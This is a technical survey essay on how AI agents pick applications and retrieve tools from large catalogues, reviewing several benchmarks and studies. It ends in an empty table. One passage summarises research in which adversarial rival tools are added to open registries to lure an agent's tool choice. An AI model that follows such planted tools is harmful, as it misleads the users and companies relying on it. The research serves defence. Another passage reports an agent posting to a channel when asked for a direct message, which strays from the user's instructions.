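Once an agent has decided to act, it must choose a program to work in. The deck for Thursday's visit might be in PowerPoint, Canva or a shared Google Drive folder, and the message to the team could go through Outlook, Slack or Teams. If the agent chooses the wrong program, every later step can run without an error and still leave the user without a deck.

*AppSelectBench* tests only the choice of application. The model gets a task and the names of about 100 common desktop applications, and must reply with one name. The benchmark scores only tasks that a single application can complete, and leaves workflows across several applications to future versions.

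### How the benchmark makes its tasks

The researchers started from the applications rather than from real users' requests. For each application, GPT-5 drafted a list of atomic tasks, the smallest operations that make sense by themselves, such as opening a file or switching the calculator to another mode. Human annotators added missing operations and removed duplicates, which left about 3,000 tasks. GPT-5 then proposed ways to chain the tasks, and experts reviewed the chains. One chain for Notepad opens a file, edits its content and saves it.

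Small programs filled in realistic file names, cities and numbers. To turn a chain into a request, the software took a written instruction for each step, dropped some at random and had a language model reword the rest. The random dropping imitates how people leave out intermediate steps. This produced about 100,000 tasks, or roughly 1,000 per application.

Every chain belongs to a known application, so the researchers had an answer for each task from the start. They also drew up groups of interchangeable applications, and a reply is correct if it matches any accepted answer. For "I want to know how is the weather today", they accept Bing Search, Google Search, the Weather application, Microsoft Edge and Google Chrome. (Google Search is missing from the list that the models see, so in practice they can score with only four of the five.)

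Most tasks probably have only one or two accepted answers. A random guess among 100 applications succeeds 1% of the time if a task has one accepted answer and 5% of the time if it has five. Random selection scored 1.6% overall and between 0.2% and 1.6% in the separate categories.

The paper, dated November 2025, has inconsistencies and unfinished parts. It refers to twelve categories of application but lists eleven, its sample tasks are labeled "TBD", and it gives the number of tasks as one hundred thousand in the abstract but one thousand in the conclusion.

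### Scores

The researchers tested nine models in three ways: with only the task and the list of application names, with a few solved examples as well, and with a short description of each application instead of examples. They also tested a rule that uses keywords rather than a language model to choose the application. For example, "sum", "cell" or "spreadsheet" leads to Excel, and "slide" leads to PowerPoint. The table gives the percentage of tasks for which each system named an accepted application.

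| System | Names only | With examples | With descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.0 | 63.5 | 64.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.4 | 60.4 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 56.7 | 56.9 | 61.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.0 | 55.0 | 57.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.2 | 54.0 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.1 | 52.9 | 57.4 |
| Phi-4 | 50.4 | 54.0 | 58.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.0 | 45.7 | 37.0 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 2.4 | 24.4 | 2.4 |
| Keyword rule | 56.0 | | |
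| Random choice | 1.6 | | |

With names only, six of the nine models did worse than the keyword rule, and GPT-5 beat it by just six points. The origin of the tasks helps explain why the rule does so well. A request that began as a list of operations in one program tends to keep that program's vocabulary. For example, "Open the cleanup utility and clean drive D:" is close to naming the answer, Disk Cleanup. Someone with a goal and no tool in mind would be more likely to complain that the computer had run out of space, without using the words "cleanup" or "drive". Another sample task begins "Navigate to the search menu", an instruction for operating a program. The benchmark therefore tests requests that omit the application's name more than it tests vague goals.

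*AppSelectBench* reports its best score for GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, and its project page has no scores for models released after the paper. The closest recent evidence is indirect. Claude Opus 5 carried out over 90% of the required operations on the simulated phone of Ning and colleagues, which it could hardly have done in the wrong applications. But the phone has far fewer applications to choose from than *AppSelectBench*, and an agent that opens an unsuitable one can go back and try another. The figure suggests that current agents usually reach a workable application eventually, but it doesn't show how often their first choice is right.

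Accuracy depends heavily on the type of application. The middle columns of the next table show the average accuracy of all nine models and GPT-5's accuracy, both averaged over the three ways of asking.

| Category | Nine models | GPT-5 | Keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming and social video | 62.3 | 74.7 | 75.4 |
| Windows core and system utilities | 58.1 | 73.1 | 63.0 |
| Creative and content production | 53.9 | 68.7 | 61.6 |
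| Browsers and search | 52.6 | 65.6 | 60.9 |
| Office and knowledge work | 48.9 | 56.8 | 55.6 |
| Communication and collaboration | 48.3 | 62.7 | 52.3 |
| AI assistants | 47.5 | 65.8 | 66.8 |
| Developer and system tools | 46.3 | 63.6 | 56.9 |
| Cloud storage and code hosting | 40.1 | 44.6 | 43.9 |
| Music and media players | 35.4 | 51.8 | 39.9 |
| Games and game utilities | 33.1 | 53.8 | 39.2 |

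The averages, which range from 62% for streaming video to 33% for games, include Gemma-3-270M, a tiny model that almost always fails without examples to copy. GPT-5 had its worst results in cloud storage, where GPT-4o mini beat it by about seven points.

### Disputed answers

Some of these failed answers would have satisfied a user. For the request to find the song "Shape of You" and play it, the only accepted answer is Spotify, but YouTube, iTunes and NetEase Cloud Music are also on the models' list, and any of them might do. The only accepted answer for "Send an email to someone" is Outlook, the one mail program on the list, but someone who uses webmail would open a browser.

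Three annotators reviewed each task in a 10% sample and judged 99.8% of the listed applications appropriate and sufficient for the task. This shows that the listed answers work, but the disputed cases concern recall, which the review did not measure because the annotators did not have to search for applications that the list had left out.

The step that drops instructions at random can create such cases. If it drops the instruction that mentions Notepad from the Notepad chain, the remaining request is to change a line in a text file and save it. Notepad++, Visual Studio Code and Word can all do that, but the only answers counted as correct are those the equivalence groups allow for Notepad. Notepad has one of the lowest F1 scores of any application, 0.50, while Word, which has distinctive features, scores 0.96. The most persistent mix-ups, which recurred in at least three models, include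 confusing Edge with Chrome. Unless the request names the browser, a model can't tell from the wording which of the two to open.

These problems also affect the paper's main finding about errors. In 76.6% of the wrong answers, the model chose an application from a different category than the correct one, and in the other 23.4% it chose the wrong application from the right category. The researchers conclude that models often misjudge what kind of program a task needs, for instance by choosing a cloud storage service to manage local files.

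But the categories separate some close substitutes. Notepad is a Windows utility and Notepad++ is a developer tool. Spotify is a music player and YouTube is streaming video, so a model that plays the song on YouTube has chosen the wrong category. Most categories are also small, so only about 12% of wrong answers would land in the right category if they were picked at random from the list. The models' wrong answers did so about twice as often. And if the 76.6% pools all nine models, as the category averages do, the two Gemma models made about a third of the errors. The models probably do misjudge the kind of program at times, but in fewer than 76.6% of their errors.

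### How much of the gap is model error

A simple calculation gives a sense of how far the answer list could be responsible. Suppose a model understands every task perfectly. In a share s of the tasks, k applications would do equally well but the list accepts only one, and the model picks among the k at random. Its score is then

1 − s(1 − 1/k).

This would equal GPT-5's best score of 64.4% if the share s were 71% with two equally good applications, or 53% with three. Equally good alternatives are implausible for a specialized program such as Wireshark, which inspects network traffic, but quite possible for playing music or editing plain text.

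The gap between strong and weak systems varies by category. In games, GPT-5 scored 53.8%, GPT-4o mini 38.2% and the keyword rule 39.2%. GPT-5 found many answers that the weaker systems missed, so those misses were real errors. In office work, GPT-5, GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-30B, Qwen3-4B and the keyword rule all scored between 55.6% and 57.1%. GPT-5 should understand office tasks better than a four-billion-parameter model or a keyword rule does, so all five systems probably get the clear cases right, and the rest depend on information that the request does not contain.

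Giving GPT-5 descriptions of the applications raised its score by only 2.4 points, so ignorance of what the programs do did not hold it back much. The paper does not check the rejected answers, so we can't tell how many were wrong and how many were usable but differed from the answer key. Without that check, 64.4% is best read as GPT-5's rate of agreement with one set of answers. Its rate of usable choices must be higher, by an amount that varies with the type of application.

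### What people choose

Before language models could operate programs, researchers studying mobile search found that people disagree about which application suits a task. Phones had search boxes in dozens of applications, and voice assistants could reach few of them. In *Target Apps Selection*, Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues (2018) proposed a single search box that would pick one or more applications, pass the query to them and show the results together. To learn which applications it should pick, they asked 625 crowdworkers to read descriptions of search tasks and name the applications they would use.

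On average, each of the 206 tasks drew 28 responses naming 7.5 different applications. For 72% of queries, people chose two applications. Google Search was the first choice for 39% of queries, so for most queries people preferred something more specific. Individuals kept to a much smaller set of applications, and a quarter used only two in all. Their habits may be wider than that suggests, because 173 of the 625 people submitted just one query. Aliannejadi and colleagues concluded that a system should first find the applications that could serve a request and then narrow them down by the user's preference.

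These crowdworkers imagined their tasks, and some were not using a phone. The team therefore ran a second study, reported in *Context-Aware Target Apps Selection and Recommendation for Enhancing Personal Mobile Assistants* (Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues, 2021), in which volunteers installed a search application on their own phones. Over 12 weeks, the researchers collected thousands of real queries and records of which applications people had opened. People often searched in the applications they used most, and knowing which applications a person had used in the past 24 hours made it easier to predict which one a query was meant for. The researchers also built a model that predicts the next application from the sequence of earlier ones and the time of day, without a query.

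An agent with no such record still has to choose, and its choices are biased. *BiasBusters* (2025) gave models groups of services that do the same job and counted how often each model chose each one. The models favored some services over others, partly because of where they appeared in the list, and most models had similar favorites. GPT-4.1 mini's choices were especially uneven, and Qwen3-235B's were the least uneven. Rewording the instructions changed which services the models favored but did not make their choices even. A model's regular choice of one of two equally suitable browsers is therefore not evidence about the user.

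*Me-Agent* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a record of a user's habits helps in choosing the application. It removed the application's name from requests such as "Play Hey Jude on QQ Music". The correct answer is the application of that type that the user opens most, so "Play Hey Jude" may have different answers for different users. The dataset covers 60 users and 33 applications, with 15 requests per user for learning and five for testing.

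Two existing phone agents that had no record of preferences chose the user's preferred application 60% and 40% of the time. When the request also didn't specify the content, as in "Play my favorite song", both fell to 20%. Me-Agent learns each user's preferences from earlier tasks and keeps them as written notes, without retraining the model. It chose correctly every time, including with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model. The first two date from 2024, so the older agents lacked information more than ability.

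All the results on choosing the application are multiples of 20%, which suggests that the perfect score comes from few test requests. More importantly, the test always counts the user's most-used application as correct, so an agent that always picks it cannot fail. One sample note in Me-Agent's instructions reads "User prefers QQ Music (75%)". That user wants something else a quarter of the time, but the test doesn't cover those occasions. Choosing the right application also doesn't guarantee the right result. In the main comparison, Me-Agent fully completed only half the tasks with "my favorite song" requests.

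### Learning the choice from earlier runs

An agent that handles similar tasks every day can use its own history to choose applications. In *TabAgent*, Levy, Shlomov and colleagues (2026) replaced the language model that makes such choices with a small classifier. They tested it on AppWorld, a simulated environment of everyday applications, using 605 successful runs of an agent called CUGA.

At each decision, the system builds a table with one row per candidate. The columns include the task, the agent's latest reasoning, the number of steps so far and how often the candidate appeared alongside others in earlier successful runs. The classifier, a set of decision trees, estimates the probability that a successful run would use each candidate. When choosing applications, it selects every candidate whose probability exceeds a threshold, so it can select several for one task.

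The classifier reached an average F1 of 97%. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the same decision reached 96%, and a Llama model given only a few examples reached 88%. BM25, a standard formula that ranks candidates by the words they share with the request, reached 75%. The comparison included no frontier model.

These scores are much higher than those on AppSelectBench, but the task is easier. AppWorld has few applications, and the functions of its music service, mail service, shop and notes program hardly overlap. The classifier was also trained on hundreds of solved tasks from the same environment, and received the agent's reasoning up to that point as input. Levy and colleagues note that even simple methods do well with so few options.

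The 97% also partly measures how well the classifier, which was trained on CUGA's runs, reproduces CUGA's choices of application. An application counts as correct if CUGA used it in a successful run, even if the task didn't need it. *ToolSearcher* notes that AppWorld tasks can often be completed in several valid ways. For that reason, AppWorld's main test set has no official list of correct tools.

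The classifier's main benefit is that it is faster and cheaper. Levy and colleagues tested it on a related job, picking the tools an agent should see. It took 2.7 milliseconds and cost a tiny fraction of a cent, compared with 7.5 seconds and about five cents for GPT-5.4. On 24 new tasks, the agent succeeded 27.1% of the time with the classifier and 29.2% with GPT-5.4. The classifier's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 points lower than GPT-5.4's to 17 points higher, so the test is too small to show that the two are equally good.

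The classifier needs a modest amount of history. On tool selection in AppWorld, it reached half its final accuracy with eight successful runs and 90% of it with 118. It can't handle a new type of task from scratch, but its confidence distinguishes right from wrong decisions fairly well (an AUROC of 0.88), so it makes sense to let it decide routine cases and send uncertain ones to the language model.

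### Choosing in practice

If the user names an application, the agent should use it. If not, it should start from the applications that are installed and signed in, since this alone settles many cases. For example, if the user has only one music service, the agent doesn't have to guess which one they prefer. AppSelectBench gives every model the same 100 applications to choose from, which makes the choice far more ambiguous than it is on most computers.

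The next step is to decide what kind of program the task needs, and only then which one. AppSelectBench recommends this order without testing it. Wang and colleagues built it into Me-Agent. If C is the set of the user's applications that fit the request and E is the record of the user's habits, the agent chooses

a* = the application a in C with the highest P(a | E),

where P(a | E) is the probability that this user would want a. Most of the risk lies in forming C, because a good record of habits can't bring back an application that the agent has already excluded. The groups should therefore follow what programs can do, with Notepad and Notepad++ together under plain text, and one application should be able to belong to several groups. When the kind of program is unclear, the agent can keep candidates from two groups.

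Short descriptions help most with specialized software and smaller models. On developer tools, they raised Qwen3-4B's score from 42.7% to 58.8%. On office work, they lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 55.0% to 51.4%, perhaps because the descriptions of several document programs are similar. A useful description should state how a program differs from similar ones, such as "holds the team's shared meeting notes" rather than "edits text," which applies to half a dozen programs. A company can base such descriptions on its own use of each program, which no model could have learned in training.

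A count of past choices can mislead an agent about what the user prefers. Ning and colleagues built three such situations into their tasks: the current request contradicts the user's habit, the habit has recently changed, or the usual option is unavailable. Their examples include choosing a type of ride or an airplane seat, but the same applies to choosing applications. Someone who switches from Slack to Teams will still have more Slack messages on record for months. Recent use should therefore count for more than old use, and a plain instruction should override both. When the usual application is unavailable, the agent should tell the user before switching to another, unless it knows that the user accepts the substitute.

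If the record is evenly split, the agent should use the test from the previous section to decide whether to ask. It can pick a music player for a song without asking. It should ask before sending a confidential deck, because an Outlook email goes to the people on the address line, while a Slack channel may include others.

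## Finding the right tools in a large catalogue

After choosing PowerPoint, an agent still has to find the tool that edits slides. It may be connected to dozens of other applications, and a company's catalogue can contain thousands of tools. Many systems therefore use a retriever, a search component that picks a shortlist of tools from the catalogue. The model receives only the definitions of the tools on the shortlist, so if the slide-editing tool is left out, the model can't call it.

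### Why the model doesn't see everything

Tool definitions take up space in a model's context window. *Tool-to-Agent Retrieval* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an MCP server whose 26 tools use more than 4,600 tokens, or about 177 each. At that rate, 500 tools would need nearly 90,000 tokens, and 18,000 tools would need about 3.2 million, eight times what GPT-5 could accept when it came out in 2025.

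Accuracy can fall long before tool descriptions fill the context window. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, from 2025, cites OpenAI's limit of 128 tools and its advice to offer fewer than 20 at a time. It also cites a study in which large sets of tools lowered some models' performance by up to 85%, though Microsoft expects newer models to be less affected. In Microsoft's survey of 1,470 MCP servers, the majority had four tools or fewer, and the largest had 256. Large catalogues come from connecting many servers, or from a few services with very many operations.

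Many benchmarks don't test whether a model can find the right tools in a large catalogue. MCP-Atlas, for instance, gives the model a short list that always includes them.

### Keyword search

The oldest method counts shared words. BM25, the ranking formula that served as a baseline for choosing applications, scores a tool t for a request q by adding up a contribution from each word w in the request. One common version is

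score(q, t) = Σ_w ln(1 + (N − n_w + 0.5)/(n_w + 0.5)) × f/(f + k₁(1 − b + bL/L̄)).

N is the number of tools in the catalogue, n_w is the number whose documentation contains the word, and f is how often the word occurs in this tool's documentation. L is the length of that documentation, and L̄ is the average across the catalogue. The constants k₁ and b control how much repetition and length matter, respectively. The logarithm gives rare words more weight. In a catalogue of 1,419 tools, a word found in the documentation of five tools has a weight of 5.6, compared with 1.0 for a word found in that of 500.

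Keyword search needs no training and works well when the request contains a distinctive term such as a product name. A vague goal contains almost no useful words to match. "Get my team ready for Thursday's client visit" shares no words with a slide editor's description, "Updates text and images in a presentation", so the editor scores zero. Matching words can also mislead. In technical documentation, for instance, "client" usually means a piece of software.

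### Embedding similarity

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system computes a vector v_t for each tool in advance. When a request arrives, it computes the request's vector v_q and ranks the tools by cosine similarity:

cos(v_q, v_t) = (v_q · v_t) / (|v_q| |v_t|).

This can match "deck" with "presentation", but it works less well when the user describes a result and the documentation describes a mechanism. *Beyond Single-Shot* (Fang and Glass, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to "make this audio recording high quality". A suitable tool is `scipy.signal.lfilter`, whose documentation describes filtering data along one dimension with an IIR or FIR filter. Connecting the request to this tool requires knowing how audio software works.

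A second difficulty is that a single vector has to represent every tool a request needs. The vector for the client-visit request, for example, may be close to those of event-planning tools and far from those of the five tools the request needs.

Fang and Glass tested tool search on ToolRet, a collection of 35 datasets with about 44,000 tools. On the datasets least like their own training data, a general embedding model put every required tool in its top ten for only 27.0% of requests. A popular remedy is to have a language model invent documentation for an ideal tool and search with that instead of the request. This raised the figure from 47.8% to 52.3% on datasets similar to the training data but lowered it from 27.0% to 21.8% on the least similar ones. Invented documentation probably helps only when the model can guess how the real documentation is worded.

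### A search function the agent calls itself

The methods above search once, using the user's words, before the agent starts. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the agent search whenever it chooses. Its simulated software company has 18,505 tools for five services, including 16,837 for Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure. The agent reaches them through a gateway with only two functions. One takes a search query and returns the definitions of the tools whose embeddings are most similar to it, and the other calls any tool the search has found.

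The agent can write its own search queries instead of using the user's words. It can search for a tool that sends messages, read the results, and search again for something that tool requires. On 175 office tasks, searching with the task description found 16.2% of the required tools in the top 20 results. When GPT-4.1 wrote its own queries, it found 44.9% while looking at an average of 13.5 tools per task.

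The researchers also ran each model with the required tools supplied at the start, which shows how much having to find them lowered its performance. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Required tools found | Tasks completed with search | Tasks completed with tools supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 69.7 | 39.4 | 48.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.0 | 39.4 | 47.4 |
| GPT-5 | 58.7 | 42.3 | 44.6 |
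| o3 | 53.1 | 37.1 | 40.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.9 | 27.4 | 36.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 32.8 | 22.9 | 38.9 |

GPT-5 completed only four fewer tasks when it had to search for tools than when it was given them, while GPT-5 mini completed 28 fewer. GPT-5 still missed about 40% of the tools on the researchers' list. Claude Opus 4.1 found more of the listed tools, but having to search reduced the number of tasks it completed by more than it did for GPT-5. The list contains only one sufficient set of tools for each task, and the agents could also write and run Python code, so recall (the share of listed tools an agent finds) understates how well a capable agent can search.

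Esfandiarpoor and colleagues report that GPT-5 kept trying different queries, or an entirely different approach, when its first attempt failed. This is a likelier reason for its success than the length of its queries, which they suggest as an explanation. GPT-5's queries were the longest, averaging 53 characters, but GPT-5 mini's were the second longest, averaging 45, and it found the fewest tools. A better embedding model improved GPT-4.1's results but made no meaningful difference to GPT-5 mini's, so a small model may need help with writing queries as well as with matching them to tools.

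Finding a tool can also distract the agent from the task. The researchers read runs in which GPT-4.1 succeeded with the tools supplied but failed when it had to search for them. In 33% of these runs, the agent found something that looked relevant and then stopped following its instructions. For example, when asked to send a direct message, it found a tool for posting to a channel, posted there and tagged the person. In another 50%, it found the right tools but missed details of the task. For example, it deleted only some of the code repositories when asked to delete them all.

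In a small test on Azure, GPT-5 and both Claude models did much better when the goal named a specific action. They completed nine of ten such tasks, which included deleting a virtual machine. On seven tasks with broader goals, such as fixing a broken application, none of the six models completed more than one. Fixing a broken application may require a tool called `list_managed_identities`, whose name has nothing in common with the complaint. Besides struggling to find the right tools, the models often assumed the most common cause of a fault without checking it, or carried out only half of a solution.

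### Planning before searching

If one vector can't represent five tools, the system can break the request into sub-goals and search for a tool for each one. For the client visit, a planner might write "find Thursday's calendar events", "search files for a presentation", "edit slides", "look up email addresses" and "send an email with an attachment". These phrases are much closer than the user's request to the way developers document tools. But the planner has to supply words that the user never said, and the system won't search for tools for any sub-goal the planner leaves out.

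Fang and Glass built this into ToolQP, a small planner that works with an existing retriever. It proceeds in four steps:

1. Write a short plan and divide it into sub-goals.
2. Write a search query for the first sub-goal and read the results.
3. Revise the query if the results look wrong, or move on to the next sub-goal.
4. Merge all the results into one list, giving each tool the best rank it reached in any search.

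Some sub-goals need several searches, so merging the results by adding up each tool's scores would favor the sub-goal with the most queries. With the best-rank rule, an email tool that came first in one search stays at the top, even if the planner searched four times for a file tool.

Fang and Glass trained the 1.7-billion-parameter planner on 10,000 examples of successful searches, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for finding the right tools. On unfamiliar datasets, the planner raised the share of requests with every required tool in the top ten from 27.0% to 35.8%. The share fell to 33.3% when the search left out the user's original request, so the plan works better when it is added to the request than when it replaces it.

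Better search also led to more completed tasks. With Qwen3-30B as the agent, the pass rate rose from 51.9% to 60.2% on one part of StableToolBench, a benchmark of public web services, and from 40.3% to 48.3% on another. Reading the results can also reveal a prerequisite that similarity search misses, such as a login token.

*Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (Zhou, Magesh and colleagues, Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, October 2026) adds a final selection step. The model plans the sub-goals, a BM25 search returns up to 15 candidate tools for each, and the model then selects one from each group of candidates. The output is a set of tools instead of a ranked list, and the researchers score it by exact match.

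In a test of 2,124 requests over a catalogue of 1,419 tools, a trained Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters got 41.5% exactly right, and a version with 1.7 billion got 37.6%. Llama-4-Maverick, a much larger model without this training, got 30.6% with the best of four methods. The top search result is often not the tool a sub-goal needs, and taking it without a selection step lowered the trained model's success by about 13%.

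The training mattered more than the procedure. Llama-4-Maverick got only 10.1% when it followed the same steps of planning, retrieving and selecting. On TaskBench, a test with small catalogues from other domains, Llama-4-Maverick beat the trained models by about eight points when it searched without a plan. A fixed plan can therefore do harm when the planner lacks knowledge of the domain. The procedure also assumes that each sub-goal needs one tool and that no sub-goal depends on another's result, which is untrue of the client visit.

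These scores are weak evidence about how models handle vague goals, because the researchers removed many of the hard cases. They kept a required tool only if someone could identify it from the request, through either a shared word or a paraphrase of what the tool does. The filter discarded 10.5% of the test requests and removed some of the required tools from others. It would probably drop contact lookup from the client visit, since the user doesn't mention addresses. The filter makes the answers fairer, but the benchmark then tests only whether models can infer needs that the wording hints at.

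### How much of the failure is search

The usual evidence that search is the main weakness comes from Mo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LiveMCPBench*. They collected 70 working MCP servers with 527 tools and wrote 95 everyday tasks, such as finding tickets or analyzing a spreadsheet. The agent searches the catalogue itself and gets five tools per search. Each tool's score combines its similarity to the query with the similarity of its server:

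score = (s_server × s_tool) × max(s_server, s_tool).

Claude Sonnet 4 completed 78.9% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4 70.5% and GPT-5 52.6%. The other nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored between 30.5% and 48.4%. A language model judged whether each task was completed, and it agreed with human judges about 80% of the time. When the researchers switched to another judge, the ranking hardly changed, but GPT-4.1's score fell from 38.9% to 27.4%.

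People then read the failed runs and gave each a single cause. Nearly half were retrieval errors, in which the agent wrote a sensible query but the search missed a suitable tool. For example, when the agent needed to convert a YouTube video to MP3, the search missed a downloader that could do it because its documentation described the task as extracting audio tracks. Mo and colleagues counted poor queries separately. In one case, the agent searched for a single tool that could both summarize the news and save it as a PDF, when the catalogue had a separate tool for each task.

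The finding is based only on the two Claude models. By the automatic judge's count, they failed 48 of their 190 runs, so "nearly half" of the failures is about two dozen cases. They were also the two best models and among those that searched most, at three to four times per task. Gemini 2.5 Pro searched 1.35 times per task and used one tool on average, although the tasks usually need several. Models that search so little may fail more often because they stop looking too soon.

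In TheMCPCompany, by contrast, most of the GPT-4.1 failures that the researchers examined came from not following instructions. One reason for the difference may be that LiveMCPBench searches with a small embedding model (0.6 billion parameters), while TheMCPCompany uses a larger commercial one. The two studies also looked at different failures. Together they suggest that bad search results cause many failures, and that good results don't guarantee a completed task.

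Several earlier methods choose a server from its short description before looking at its tools, so they can miss a useful tool that the description doesn't mention. Lumer and colleagues put the descriptions of servers and tools into one index. Their system finds the best match and returns that server or, if the match is a tool, the server it belongs to. They tested this on the same 70 servers, and the table shows the share of required servers that each method found.

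| Method | First result | First five results |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 20% | 20% |
| MCPZero | 44% | 70% |
| ScaleMCP | 49% | 74% |
| Servers and tools in one index | 61% | 83% |

The gain held for all eight embedding models in a separate comparison with MCPZero. Keyword search found the right server no more often in its top five results than in its first, as one would expect if most server descriptions share no useful words with the query. The 83% overstates how well the search would work for a user, because the researchers searched separately for each step of a task, after much of the vagueness had been removed, and a system that finds the right server must still choose the right tool.

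### Defective descriptions

All these methods depend on developers' descriptions of their tools. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, compared descriptions with code for 10,831 public MCP servers collected in March 2025. They sorted the defects into 18 types, and the most common are listed below.

| Defect | Cases |
|---|---|
| Tool name also used elsewhere | 7,894 |
| Confusing account of what the tool does | 3,572 |
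| Wrong meaning given for an input | 3,449 |
| No description of the result | 3,093 |
| No indication of when to use the tool | 2,972 |
| Irrelevant detail | 2,904 |

The counts are approximate, because GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive model from 2024, identified the defects. Some defects also matter more than others. A generic name such as `read_file` causes trouble only when a user connects two servers that both use it. An incorrect description of an input can make a call go wrong even when the agent has picked the right tool.

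Wang and colleagues then measured how descriptions affect choice. They took ten groups of five real servers that do the same job, such as managing files or calendars, and repaired the description of one server in each group. They replaced the tools' names with random identifiers so the names couldn't influence the result. Given 100 requests per group, GPT-4o mini chose the repaired server 72% of the time. It did so for 78% of the briefest requests, such as "Read file", and 68% of the most detailed.

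The researchers compare the 72% with the 20% expected from random choice, but *BiasBusters* found that models don't choose evenly among equivalent services. The fair comparison would be with each server's share before the repair, which the researchers don't report, so the true gain could be larger or smaller than 52 points. Since the five servers do the same job, a higher share benefits the server's developer more than the user.

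A related experiment is more useful for writing tool descriptions because it shows which part to fix first. Clearly stating what the tool does and when to use it raised the selection rate by 11.6 percentage points on average, and by 14.2 points for the briefest requests. Full details of inputs, results and side effects added 3.6 points for brief requests and 8.3 for detailed ones. For vague goals, the purpose should therefore come first, in words that a user might choose. For example, the YouTube downloader's description could have said that it converts videos to MP3.

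Rewriting tool descriptions can also save time after a tool has been chosen. Microsoft cites an Anthropic test in which an agent tried out faulty tools and rewrote their descriptions, which cut the time to complete tasks by 40%.

### Tools that get in each other's way

Tools that work well separately can make an agent slower, more expensive or more likely to fail when they are available together. Microsoft calls this tool-space interference. Its example is an agent that can already browse the web and run commands, and is then given a GitHub server. The agent must now choose among three ways to do every GitHub task, and the three don't share state. If it switches to another branch in the browser, the command line stays on the old one, so an agent that mixes methods may edit the wrong version of the code.

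In Microsoft's survey, 775 tools shared a name with a tool on another server, and the name "search" appeared on 32 servers. Some software stops with an error when two connected tools have the same name, while Claude Code adds a unique prefix to each. The prefixes prevent the clash but don't help the model choose among `web_search`, `search_web` and `google_search`. Similar tools can also fill a shortlist. If six web search tools match a query about equally well, they can take every place on a five-place shortlist and exclude the file search tool that the agent needed.

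Microsoft recommends grouping tools so that an agent first picks a category and then a tool within it. GitHub's server and the code editor VS Code already let agents or users switch groups of tools on and off. Grouping has the same weakness as choosing a server by its summary, because a tool in an unexpected group stays hidden.

Interference is worse when developers have a reason to attract the agent's attention. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) examined what happens when outsiders can add tools to a catalogue, as they can in open registries. A language model wrote plausible rival tools and revised them between rounds based on what the agent picked. The agent passed a trial only if it chose a satisfactory tool in all ten rounds.

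From 1,000 such trials, the researchers computed a 95% confidence upper limit on the agent's true pass rate. The limit was about 20% in two tests, one with rival tools that looked more authoritative and one with many near-copies of existing tools. It was still below 50% when the researchers made sure that the shortlist always included a satisfactory tool, so the agent was vulnerable when selecting a tool as well as when searching for one. None of the five countermeasures they tried solved the problem in the two hardest tests.

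The ten-round rule makes these figures worse than they would be for a single choice. An agent that chose well in 85% of rounds, independently each time, would pass about 20% of trials (0.85¹⁰). The selecting models were also small, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and the rivals improved from round to round. The results therefore don't predict how often a leading model would choose badly in an ordinary catalogue. Still, they give a company a reason to decide which servers its agents may search, because the test relies on strangers being able to add to the list.

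### Learning from past requests

Past requests could help when users' words differ from those in the tool descriptions. If someone once asked to "get the deck ready" and the agent used the slide editor, the system can store that request with the tool, and a search will find the tool the next time a user mentions a deck. But tools without any history then become harder to find.

Chakraborty (2026), in *Folding Pooled Usage Examples into the Tool Index Lowers Retrieval*, measured the effect of adding past requests to the tool index on three catalogues. The simplest approach adds each past request as an extra entry for its tool and ranks the tool by its best-matching entry. A tool with 20 stored requests then has 21 chances to match, while an unused tool has only its documentation. The extra entries can therefore lower an unused tool's rank but never raise it.

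The alternative keeps two scores for each tool. Let a be the similarity between the request and the tool's documentation, and u the similarity between the request and the tool's closest past request. Chakraborty first standardizes each score by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, written z(a) and z(u). The combined score is

s = (1 − w) z(a) + w z(u) for a tool with past requests, and s = z(a) for a tool without any.

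The weight w, between 0 and 1, was tuned on separate data. The table shows how often, in percent, a correct tool reached the top five.

| Catalogue and type of tool | Documentation only | Requests as extra entries | Two separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableToolBench, unused | 73.3 | 40.0 | 78.5 |
| StableToolBench, other | 65.8 | 80.1 | 80.5 |
| TOUCAN, unused | 48.6 | 20.3 | 50.6 |
| TOUCAN, other | 32.3 | 61.2 | 48.8 |
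| ToolRet, unused | 30.6 | 29.0 | 29.4 |
| ToolRet, other | 33.1 | 37.4 | 36.3 |

Extra entries lowered performance on unused tools by about 30 points in two catalogues. The effect on ToolRet was small, possibly because few of its tools had any past requests. Using separate scores avoided nearly all of the loss, but on TOUCAN it also removed almost half of the gain for the other tools. The better choice depends on how often users need previously unused tools.

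As a control, Chakraborty replaced the stored requests with text of the same length, taken mostly from other tools' requests. The loss for unused tools was about the same as before, but the benefit for used tools disappeared. So the harm doesn't depend on the stored requests being relevant. The study measured only search, without an agent, so the effect on completed tasks is unknown. A company that adds a new application should still check that its agents can find the new tools, because an average over all requests can hide the loss.

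### How long the shortlist should be

A longer shortlist is more likely to contain the right tool, but it gives the model more wrong ones to choose from. Let r(k) be the probability that the required tool is among the first k results, and c(k) the probability that the model picks it if it is there. The probability of getting a step right is

P(k) = r(k) × c(k).

The figures below are invented to show the pattern. The fifth column assumes that a goal needs five tools, that each tool needs its own search, and that errors in those searches are independent. The last column assumes 177 tokens per tool, as in Lumer and colleagues' example.

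| Tools shown (k) | On the list, r | Picked if listed, c | Step right | All five steps right | Tokens per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
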